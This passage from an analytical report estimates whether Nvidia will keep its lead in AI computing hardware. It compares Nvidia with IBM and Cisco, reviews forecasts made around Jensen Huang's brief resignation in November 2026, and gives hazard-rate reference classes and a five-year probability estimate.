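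IBM may be a better comparison, because it kept first place in mainframes while computing moved to other machines. Nvidia could hold 95% of data centre GPUs for many years while the largest AI companies do most of their work on other chips. A forecast that Nvidia would keep its lead would then be correct by Futurum's measure, even though Nvidia had become less important.

The other popular comparison is with Cisco, which made the routers and switches that carried internet traffic. In March 2000 it was briefly the most valuable company in the world. Its shares then fell by nearly 90% in two and a half years and didn't regain their peak until December 2025. But its revenue fell by only about 15%, from $22.3 billion in its 2001 financial year to $18.9 billion in the next, and it remained the leading maker of network equipment. Newer firms such as Arista eventually took much of the business in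 large data centres.

Cisco kept its lead for many years after 2000, although forecasts that its shares were far too expensive proved right within months. Calling Nvidia "the next Cisco" is a forecast about demand and share prices, so it could prove right even if Nvidia keeps its lead.

The comparison with Cisco is partly persuasive on demand. Cisco lent money to young telephone companies that bought its equipment, and many of them failed. Nvidia has put some of its profits into AI companies that buy its chips, which Marketplace says led to more sales. *No Leather Jacket Required* (Patience, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the smaller cloud companies Nvidia had helped to finance were finding it harder to raise money. The comparison is weaker on share price. Cisco's shares cost well over 100 times its yearly earnings in 2000, while Nvidia's market value of roughly $4 trillion in mid-November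 was about 33 times its profit in its last full financial year. Most of Nvidia's revenue also comes from some of the richest companies in the world. Those companies could still cut their spending at the same time, which would hurt Nvidia's sales much more than its market share.

### Huang's departure and return

Jensen Huang, who had run Nvidia since its founding, resigned on 12 November 2026 after reports about his personal conduct, and the board reinstated him on 23 November. Between 9 and 12 November, Nvidia's shares fell 11%, while AMD's rose 30% and Broadcom's 24%, according to 郑. The brokers Truist and Evercore ISI cut their price targets for Nvidia by about half or more.

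Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, told Marketplace that the upheaval over Huang's exit could make Nvidia's share slip further. The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers* predicted that it would reinforce an existing shift in opinion towards rivals. *Jensen Huang or Not, NVIDIA Is Still the One to Beat* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) predicted that the lead would last. Patience thought that Nvidia might be better off without Huang. The investor Duan Yongping expected no short-term effect but a weaker company in three to five years if its management was poor. These forecasts were about Nvidia without Huang, so nobody can score them now that he has returned. None of them gave a figure for market share, and buyers who had ordered chips for 2027 could hardly have changed their plans in eleven days.

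### A five-year forecast

One forecasting question that anyone could score is whether Nvidia will ship more AI computing power in 2031 than any other designer, by Epoch AI's count. The hazard rates calculated earlier for other leaders give a first estimate, which depends heavily on which leaders are included.

| Reference class | Hazard rate per year | Chance of still leading after five years |
|---|---|---|
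| Consumer brands, slowest-changing group | 1.3% | 94% |
| Ten computing leaders, loss of rank | 1.4% | 93% |
| All brands that led in 1923 | 2.0% | 90% |
| Ten computing leaders, loss of rank or importance | 3.9% | 82% |
| Consumer brands, fastest-changing group | 5.6% | 75% |
| The computing leaders without IBM's mainframes and Intel, loss of rank or importance | 5.9% | 74% |

A forecaster who compares Nvidia to Intel will estimate about 93%, while one who compares it to Symbian or Sun will estimate about 74%.

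Under Sutton's random-walk benchmark, the chance that Google overtakes Nvidia within five years depends just as heavily on how much market shares usually move. Nvidia's share is 65.5% and Google's is 22%. If shares move as little as in the earlier examples, about five points a year for a firm of Nvidia's size, the chance is far below 1%. If Nvidia's share typically moves by 16 points a year, the chance is about 28%. Nobody knows which is closer, because Epoch's count has included five designers only since 2024. Nvidia's share in China fell 21 points in well under a year.

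Nvidia's reserved capacity makes it very unlikely that a rival will overtake it before 2028, which leaves about three years in which it could realistically lose its lead, instead of five. But Nvidia sells half its output to companies that are designing replacements for its chips, which most leaders in the reference classes didn't do. Within this range, around 80% seems a reasonable estimate of the chance that Nvidia will still be first in 2031, with perhaps an even chance that it will still supply more than half of all AI computing power. The second estimate rests on judgement alone, because none of the reference classes has data on how far a leader's share fell while it stayed in front.
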